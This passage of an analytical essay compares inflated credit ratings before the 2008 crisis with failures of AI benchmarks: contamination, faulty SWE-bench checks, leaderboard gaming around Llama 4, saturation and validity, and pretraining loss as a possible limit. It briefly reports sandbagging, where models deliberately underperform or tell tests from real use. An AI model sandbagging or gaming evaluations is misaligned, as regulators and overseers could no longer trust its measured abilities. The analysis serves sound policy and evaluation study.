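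There is some evidence that this happened after 1975. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compares companies rated before the SEC's rule with companies given the same rating after it. Those first rated Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, after the rule were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade later. The comparison cannot fully separate the rule's effect from that of other changes, such as the shift to issuers paying for their own ratings a few years earlier. The economic historian Richard Sylla regards the SEC's decision as a minor detail and thinks critics underrate the work of the agencies' analysts.

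### One assumption behind every AAA tranche

Ratings also spread shared errors, as a small mortgage security can show. A bank pools 100 home loans of $200,000 each, worth $20 million. Each loan has a 5% chance of default, and each default costs $100,000. The bank sells the right to the borrowers' payments in three slices, called *tranches*. The junior tranche, worth $1 million, absorbs the losses from the first ten defaults. The middle tranche, worth $400,000, absorbs the next four. The senior tranche, worth the remaining $18.6 million, loses nothing until the fifteenth default.

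To rate the senior tranche, an agency has to assume how correlated defaults are. Suppose it assumes that they are independent, so that one family's default does not make another's more likely. The pool will have five defaults on average, and under this assumption the chance of fifteen or more is about 1 in 7,400, so the agency rates the tranche AAA.

Now suppose that house prices affect all the loans. There is a 90% chance that prices hold up, in which case each loan has a 3% chance of default. There is a 10% chance that they fall everywhere, and then each loan's chance of default is 23%. The average is still 5%, because 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, so someone who checked the average risk of the loans would find nothing wrong. But the results for the tranches are very different:

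| | Independent defaults | Shared house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the middle tranche loses money | 1.1% | 10% |
| Chance that the senior tranche loses money | 0.014% | 9.8% |
| Average loss on the senior tranche | 0.0001% | 0.48% |

AAA investments have historically had an expected loss below 0.05%, and BBB investments below 1%, according to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The senior tranche's average loss of 0.48% puts it closer to BBB.

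The error becomes much worse when many securities share it. Among 1,000 securities with the same structure but different loans, probably none of the AAA tranches would lose money if defaults were independent. If all the loans depend on the same house prices, there is a 90% chance that almost no tranche loses money and a 10% chance that about 980 do, losing 4.8% of their value on average. Buying a little of each offers no protection. At a 20% risk weight, a bank holds $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these tranches but loses $4.80 if house prices fall.

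Banks then repeated the process by pooling the middle tranches of many mortgage securities into a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) and dividing it into new tranches, with another AAA tranche at the top. When house prices fall, nearly all the middle tranches in the example are wiped out together, leaving little to pay even the CDO's senior investors.

For the senior tranche to be as safe as the agency thought, the tranches below it would have to absorb losses of about 18% of the pool's value instead of 7%. The bank would then have $2.2 million less AAA debt to sell. Because the bank is the agency's customer and gains a lot from an optimistic assumption about defaults, it is hard to tell whether such an assumption is an honest mistake or a favour to the bank.

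### What happened to the AAA securities

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found in its 2011 final report that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

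*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches across all kinds of securitisation in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. Downgrades came in waves, and on one day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 residential mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Because rules referred to ratings, downgrades forced some investors to sell and raised others' capital requirements when buyers were hardest to find.

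### Honest error or bad incentives

The agencies' own explanation was that they had made a mistake. A Moody's executive told the commission that in early 2007 the firm believed its mortgage securities had enough protection against losses (Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). Benmelech and Dlugosz offer some support for this view. They argue that CDOs were so alike that a mistake in a rating model spread to many of them, and that the models did not properly account for how a weak economy makes defaults happen together.

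The models were only part of the problem, because the ratings also departed from them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. An earlier version of the paper reported that AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than a top agency's own model implied. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, which suggests that the agency's analysts were not adjusting for real strengths that the model had missed.

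*CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007–2009*, a 2010 paper by Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, examined securities issued from 1996 to 2008 and backed by loans on commercial property such as offices and shops. Unlike home loans, these loans had not become noticeably riskier, and their defaults during the crisis were in line with earlier downturns. But the rating agencies had let the lower-ranked tranches, which absorb losses before the AAA tranches do, shrink too far. In 2002, US regulators had sharply reduced the capital banks needed for top-rated securities of this kind, which made an AAA rating more valuable.

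More competition did not solve the problem. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied company ratings as Fitch took market share from Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Because borrowers are the agencies' customers, an agency that fears losing them to a rival has a reason to rate them generously.

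A second rating was not much protection either. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. The two agencies often disagreed about how defaults move together, yet they approved AAA tranches of the same size, and each made larger adjustments when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite pattern across securitisations more broadly. Single-rated tranches were more likely to be downgraded, which better fits issuers shopping between agencies for a rating. The two results cover different securities, so shopping could have mattered in one market and pressure to match a rival in the other.

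The agencies may have been poor at their work rather than corrupt. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013) suggests that their privileged position gave them little reason to become good at it, since customers needed their ratings anyway and minimal competence was enough. White points out that the issuer-pays model had existed since the early 1970s without causing a disaster on this scale for decades, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

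The most plausible account combines error and incentives. A shared assumption about defaults explains why so many securities failed together, and the agencies' incentives explain why their mistakes so often favoured the customer. If a regulator changed only who pays the agencies, the shared assumption would remain.

### The case for using ratings

Ratings did contain useful information. Partnoy, though a critic, cites a study of American bonds from 1900 to 1943 in which about 10% of those Moody's rated Aaa defaulted, compared with more than 40% of those it rated Ba. As with banks' internal models, the ranking was more reliable than the level of risk people inferred from each grade.

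De Laurentis argues in *Ratings and Banking Regulation* (2025) that Basel II used ratings productively. Ratings gave small banks, which could not build their own models, a way to distinguish between borrowers that Basel I had treated alike. Outside ratings also spare the government from judging thousands of companies itself. When some members of Congress considered a federal rating agency in the 1970s, witnesses attacked the idea as a threat to state and local independence.

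These benefits are greatest for ordinary company bonds, where agencies have decades of defaults to learn from and no single borrower provides much of their income. Mortgage CDOs had a short history, and a few large banks brought the agencies a lot of business.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and replace them with other standards of creditworthiness. That year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, published principles for reducing mechanical reliance on ratings. The Board wanted banks and investors to make their own assessments and warned about cliff effects, in which a downgrade past a cut-off forces many investors to sell at once.

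US bank regulators replaced the investment-grade test with a requirement that banks judge whether a borrower can meet its commitments. Rating agencies thus lost their power to grant permission, but part of the judgement returned to banks that profit from a favourable answer. Partnoy had instead proposed using credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. Spreads react faster than ratings and no agency can sell them, but a rule based on them would loosen requirements in a boom and tighten them in a panic. Other countries have kept ratings, and De Laurentis says the EU's latest capital rules rely on them even more, including for smaller companies.

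Section 939A did not cover insurance, which US states regulate. State insurance supervisors, who coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had already begun changing their own rules in 2009. They stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for residential mortgage securities, and then for commercial ones, and instead commissioned loss estimates from the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock. Ratings had become too harsh for some of these securities. A bond rated CCC might have a projected loss of only 1% but require capital of 23%, according to American Banker's *NAIC Ratings Gain Importance*.

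The new method compared a bond's expected loss with its value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose an insurer lists a bond with a face value of $100 in its accounts at $80, and the model predicts it will pay back $85. The insurer has no expected loss on its $80, so it has to hold very little capital against the bond. If house prices then fall and the bond pays back only $60, the insurer loses a quarter of its investment and has almost no capital set aside to cover the loss.

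*Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) finds the reform flawed because the capital covered expected losses but not bad outcomes. By 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system, a fall of 81%. The change applied only to mortgage securities, so Becker and Opp compared them with insurers' other investments and found that insurers took more risk where the new method applied. The state supervisors had solved the conflict of interest by choosing and paying for the estimates themselves, but expected losses were the wrong basis for setting capital.

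### Private ratings at insurers

For most other bonds, insurers still depend on ratings. About 80% of US insurers' fixed-income securities qualify for a system that automatically converts an agency's rating into a regulatory grade, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), a briefing from a securitisation trade group. The grade determines how much capital the insurer needs.

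The old scale had six grades, and an AAA bond required the same capital as an A- bond. Insurers could therefore earn more by choosing the riskier bonds within each grade. In 2017 the NAIC proposed a finer scale, and a version with 20 grades took effect at the end of 2021. The new scale matched capital to risk more closely, but it also made a small improvement in a bond's rating worth money.

*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied what insurers did next. Life insurers' holdings of bonds with *private letter ratings*, which the agency shows only to the party that pays for them, grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025. The insurers that stood to lose most from the capital reform increased their use of private ratings more than other insurers did. Insurers say they use these ratings to keep sensitive information confidential,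 but that need should not depend on the reform.

Drexler and Polacek compared about 10,000 privately rated bonds with about 76,000 publicly rated ones that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. After adjusting for other differences between the bonds, they found that the privately rated ones paid 1.26 percentage points more interest. Part of the extra interest compensated investors for holding bonds that are harder to sell, a risk that ratings don't measure. To isolate default risk, they looked at which bonds defaulted and found that the private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

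This is important evidence about the cause of inflated ratings because the investor pays for the rating. After the 2008 crisis, critics often recommended returning to investor-paid ratings to cure the agencies' conflict of interest, and earlier studies had found such ratings more cautious. But an insurer wants a high grade for the bonds it holds if the grade lowers its capital requirement. The Basel Committee anticipated part of the problem in 2004, when it refused to let banks use securitisation ratings available only to the parties to a deal.

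The size of the problem remains in dispute. NAIC analysts warned that private ratings were much higher than the grades the NAIC's own staff would give and could leave insurers with too little capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The NAIC later withdrew a report that found widespread ratings inflation, according to CeFPro Connect's *Private credit risks spark clash between regulators and insurers* (2026). Powell and Morris (2026), in *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, argue for a calibrated response instead of broad restrictions.

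*Private Credit* (2026), a rebuttal of a Columbia Business School study, points out that privately rated bonds in the study later suffered more write-downs but fewer downgrades than publicly rated bonds of the same regulatory grade. The write-downs are better evidence because an agency that rated a bond too high may also be slow to downgrade it, whereas an insurer has little reason to record a loss that has not occurred.

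The NAIC has kept automatic grades but given its staff the power to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. Staff can compare the rating with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds and check whether the bond pays more interest than expected for its grade. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but *Private Credit*, a commentary from the rating agency KBRA, reported a delay. NAIC minutes from later in the year describe the power as operational. In September the NAIC proposed tighter solvency rules for insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit, with new checks on ratings and valuations, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

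## How AI scores go wrong, and how far the banking comparison holds

Almost no laws yet make an AI benchmark score decisive, so nobody can study developers under such a law the way economists have studied banks and insurers. But developers already compete on scores because customers and investors compare them. Several well-known benchmarks have failed under that pressure, and some had unintentional faults.

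### Leaked answers and faulty marking

From August 2024, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as their standard test of whether a model can do a programmer's work. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. The change must pass all of a set of hidden checks, which test whether it fixes the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI built the set of tasks with software engineers. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, and those with unfair checks or vague descriptions were removed.

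Despite this care, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were to blame. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). Some checks required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function called get_annotation, so a model failed if it fixed the problem with a function of any other name. Other checks tested for repairs that the description had not requested.

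OpenAI also found *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's identification number. Contamination can happen without any developer cheating, because the tasks come from public code that many companies use for training.

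A high score is especially hard to interpret because faulty checks lower scores and contamination raises them. If about 82 of the 500 tasks are practically impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced a feature the hidden checks required. A legal cut-off at 90% would therefore have selected mainly models that had memorized answers. OpenAI, which sells its own models, does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's total. Epoch AI, a research group that tests other companies' models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

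### Picking the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public website run by a company called LMArena and later Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. A developer can enter many versions privately and publish only the best result, which raises its score without improving its models.

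In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To measure how much a developer can gain from this practice, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

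The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, and a developer who can choose among scores benefits from that margin. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of about 10 points, roughly what the published margins imply, the top score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 20 points above their true level.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that every developer may test several versions, and that the bias vanishes quickly as fresh votes come in. New votes do correct for a version that scored well by luck, but not for one that the developer trained to please these particular voters. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more and more data from the site, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's rankings rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The Decoder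 reports that LMArena considers it good to fit models to millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for a site that measures preferences, but a regulator who used the score as a proxy for general ability would have to call it gaming. Most of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though their experiment with identical copies does not depend on their view of the site.

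The released version of an AI model can rank far below the version that earned the published score, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. Meta's Maverick model ranked second on the voting website, but the entry was an "experimental chat version", not the model that the public could download (Malik, 2025, *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*). About a week after the launch, the public version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*). The website's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The rules did not specifically forbid this customisation (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

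Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, since neighbouring models often have almost equal scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public version 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

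### Saturation

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models all score near the maximum. Epoch AI lists top scores of 98% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Maverick, released as recently as April 2025, scored 0% on those puzzles. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models also exceed 90% on MMLU, for years the most popular test of general knowledge.

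Esposito and Zhang explain why such scores carry so little information. A question that every leading model answers correctly cannot separate them, and neither can one that they all get wrong. They write the usefulness of a question as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z is how far the question has leaked. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. The benchmark's validity, B in their equation for a score, is the weighted sum of d over all questions. The questions stay the same while c rises, so B shrinks.

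If the leading models all answer the same 950 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, only the other 50 can distinguish them. A developer whose training data happens to contain 20 of those answers gains two percentage points, enough to move from the middle of the group to the top. Every new model also clears a legal pass mark of 80% or sets off a capability trigger at 80%, so neither threshold helps the regulator decide which models deserve attention first.

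### Measuring something else

A test has *construct validity* if its score is good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% had a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody argued that it was. The review also left out most benchmarks published by companies.

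Bean and colleagues show how a sensible-looking test can mislead. Many benchmarks reuse questions from human exams. If an exam did not allow calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's high score does not show that it can handle larger ones.

A direct way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same thing rank models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 48 benchmarks after dropping eight others that were saturated or had formatting problems. Tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with one another. Safety tests with the same label often did not, and some pairs of tests for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. A test's scoring method was a better predictor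 than its subject of which other tests it agreed with.

Their most useful case for a regulator is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ followed the scores on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. If a law required 90% on BBQ, a developer might comply by building a model that reasons better, and officials would record a fall in prejudice that had not happened. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias.

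Desai and colleagues do not conclude that safety tests are badly made, because "bias" may cover several separate problems that need not occur together. But if the tests measure different things, the choice of official test still decides which companies comply with a single-score rule.

### Best performance and reliable performance

Most benchmarks count how many questions a model answers correctly in one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a group. The weakest of the 18 models could solve almost every group at least once, but solved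 fewer than a fifth consistently.

These results make the models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers involved pictures. Models are inconsistent on other benchmarks too. They gave differing answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed, according to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025).

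An average score understates what a model can do over repeated attempts and overstates how reliably it completes long tasks, so whether to use its best result or a measure of reliability depends on the harm in question. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask the same question a hundred times and needs only one good answer, so a capability trigger should use the best result. A hospital that lets a model handle prescriptions needs it to be right every time. If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without an error in only 22% of cases, assuming its mistakes are independent.

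A score can also mislead if the developer or the model deliberately keeps it below the model's true ability, which is called *sandbagging*. By February 2026, models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undiscovered before release.

### Where the comparison with banks holds

AI developers can influence their scores at least as much as banks could. Submitting 27 versions of a model and publishing the best score is much like approaching several rating agencies and hiring the most generous. Developers can also change what is being tested, by training a model on questions like the official ones. A bank could lower its estimate of a borrower's risk, but it could not change the borrower to suit the formula.

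The second similarity is that a small change in the score can have large consequences. Under Basel II, a one-notch change in a rating could change the capital a bank needed for €100 million of a securitisation by €20 million. Nobody has yet measured how much missing an AI cut-off would cost a company, but a delay of a few months is expensive for a product that rivals may overtake within a year. Meta tested 27 versions for a leaderboard rank that had no legal consequences. Companies would have a stronger reason to do the same if the score determined whether they could legally sell a model.

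A shared error has already happened in AI too. Almost every leading developer reported results on SWE-bench Verified, so the same faulty checks lowered all their scores, and 18 months passed between the benchmark's release and OpenAI's audit. During that time, anyone who saw progress slow near 80% could have mistaken faulty marking for a limit of the technology. A shared error would do a different kind of damage in AI than in finance. Banks lost money together because house prices fell everywhere. If an official test for help with weapons had a blind spot, an attacker could choose among several wrongly cleared models and would need only one.

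### Too few disasters to check against

The banking comparison is weakest in checking forecasts against results. Loans default often enough for a supervisor to do this, but severe harms from AI are much rarer. In the German study, banks predicted that 1.8% of certain loans would default, and 2.6% did. Suppose a bank has 10,000 such loans, and a regulator believes that each of 20 approved AI models has a 1% chance of causing a severe incident within a year when the true chance is 5%.

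| | 10,000 loans | 20 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate | 1.8% | 1% |
| True rate | 2.6% | 5% |
| Events predicted in a year | 180 | 0.2 |
| Events to expect in a year | 260 | 1 |
| Chance that the year looks no worse than predicted | Less than 1 in a million | 36% |

The bank's error is smaller but shows up within a year, although a recession would blur the picture somewhat by making borrowers default together. The AI regulator has underestimated the risk by a factor of five and still has a 36% chance of seeing no incident in that time. A true risk of 5% would begin to look implausible only after three years without an incident. This difference makes relying on a single score riskier in AI than in banking, because a bad score can stay in use for years without anyone being able to show that it is bad. Banking has a similar problem on a smaller scale with loans to governments, where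 defaults are rare and banks' estimates differed most.

A bank cannot rerun last year's lending, but an evaluator can give a model the same test a thousand times with different wording or better tools. This makes relying on a single AI score somewhat safer, because evaluators can find measurement errors quickly. However, repeating the test does not show whether the score predicts harm. Regulators can compare scores with minor failures, which are common enough to count, but a model that rarely insults its users may still help an expert attacker.

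### Tests that age in months

A default means much the same today as it did when Moody rated his first railroad bonds in 1909, so decades of records help show how well ratings predict defaults. An AI benchmark may not last long enough to build up such a record. On ARC-AGI-2, a major company's new model scored 0%, and less than two years later the best score was 96%. If a regulator needs three years to test whether a score predicts serious incidents, developers will have replaced the models in the data, and probably the benchmark, before the test is finished.

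A pass mark becomes riskier as its test ages, because models clear it by becoming generally stronger or by having seen the questions, and officials keep approving them on evidence that has become weak. An ageing trigger mostly wastes more effort, because it catches more and more models, including harmless ones. It rarely lets a dangerous model through unless developers learn to stay below it. Renewing the tests can slow both effects, but results from each new version can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

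### A small number of developers

German supervisors had too few examiners for the internal models of 45 banks. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for advanced AI in 2025. With so few companies, an AI regulator could study every leading model in detail, so it needs a single score less and is more likely to notice when one is misleading. In that respect, a single score is safer in AI than in banking, provided that the regulator has the staff and the right to examine the models.

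Having few developers makes errors easier to find, but it also removes a useful check. The Basel Committee could spot outliers because 32 banks had assessed the same borrowers. If five developers take a test and one scores far from the rest, a regulator can hardly tell from the scores alone whether that developer gamed the test or built a different kind of model. Missed errors also do more harm when there are few developers, because wrongly clearing one model affects every business that has built products on it.

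### Developers who want high scores

A bank had nothing to gain from appearing riskier than it was, so its incentives all pushed its risk estimates down. AI developers, by contrast, want to look capable. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that they "love to list in their model releases". When a capability trigger uses a test that customers follow, as Magic's does, this incentive to score well makes a single score safer to rely on than a bank's own estimate.

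Marketing worsens the problems with a pass mark, because the law and the market then both reward a higher score. The Llama 4 episode happened under market pressure alone. Customers provide some discipline. Anyone could download the public version of Maverick and see that it was not the model on the leaderboard, and the discrepancy came out within days. Bond ratings lost much of this protection once the law required them. But few customers will notice if a model contains too much information about making pathogens, and those who notice may not object.

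Even for a trigger, the protection works only if the regulator and the customers see scores from the same model. A developer that uses different versions for different benchmarks, as LeCun said Meta did, can advertise a strong version and submit a weaker one for the official test. Chatbot Arena has partly addressed this problem since the Llama 4 affair. Its April policy (Arena, 2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they intend to release.

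## Choosing what to measure: the dispute over pretraining loss

Benchmark questions leak and benchmarks become less useful over time, so regulators have reason to look for a measure without these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text, and should build shared safety standards on that measure. Anthropic replied within two weeks, and outside researchers joined the debate. No law uses the measure yet, but the exchange helps show how to judge such measures because both companies published figures that they normally keep secret.

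### Loss and perplexity

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called *pretraining*, it works through a huge body of text and learns to guess each next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. To see how well it has learned, developers test it on text it has never seen and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The *pretraining loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

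L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here is the calculation for a test of only four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct token | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Negative logarithm | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 1.9, so the model is roughly as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Since either figure determines the other, people in this dispute use the two terms almost interchangeably.

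OpenAI tests its models on code from its private codebase, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

### The case for a limit on loss

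Companies use many techniques to improve their models, but Pachocki thinks these mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so surprising new abilities appear mainly when prediction improves. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expects more of these abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He adds that he does not know what they will be and that companies may not be testing for them. This is his best argument, because a benchmark can only measure an ability that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas officials can treat a falling loss as a warning that something new is likely before anyone knows what to test.

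The measure also has a longer record than most benchmarks. OpenAI has tracked it privately since at least 2019 and has now published results for 13 models. It needs no marking scheme, so it avoids the kind of faulty checks that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, and private code is unlikely to leak into training data. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among that model's developers, records their joke that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

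Loss also has an advantage over training compute, because it falls when a company finds a better training method, even without more compute. Such gains are large. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

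Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the tools now used to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, since he expects today's auditing methods to work less well as models improve. The limits would be voluntary. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed with a broader call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither essay names an outside verifier.

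A legislator could easily turn this into a single-score rule, although it isn't one now. The passage that sets out the limits names only one measure, perplexity, and "other measurements" is the sort of phrase that people leave out when they draft a clause.

Pachocki himself also named four weaknesses of the measure. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible loss is above zero. Without knowing that minimum, a regulator cannot tell whether a further fall of 0.05 is a small step or most of the improvement still possible.

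### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. An agency that had set a limit in 2025 and expected the old trend to continue would have had very little time to prepare.

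The ratio is uncertain. METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern but casts doubt on it.

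The break may also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research almost at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the steep trend need not continue. Thirteen data points are too few to confirm this explanation or rule it out. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had never flattened as much as OpenAI's.

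### Equal loss, unequal ability

After pretraining, developers train a model further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming comes from this stage. Pretraining loss cannot reflect that progress because it is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

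Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply, calls loss an excellent research tool but counts this among three drawbacks of using it for a limit. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

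| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, yet its index value is 12 points lower. A law forbidding any model with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, with index values of 130, 133 and 140.

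One defense of using loss is that a limit should apply to what a model might become. GPT-4.5, for example, might have overtaken o3 with the same later training. This is a fair argument for using loss as an early warning, but the limit would still miss a model whose pretraining loss stays above it and that becomes dangerous through later training alone.

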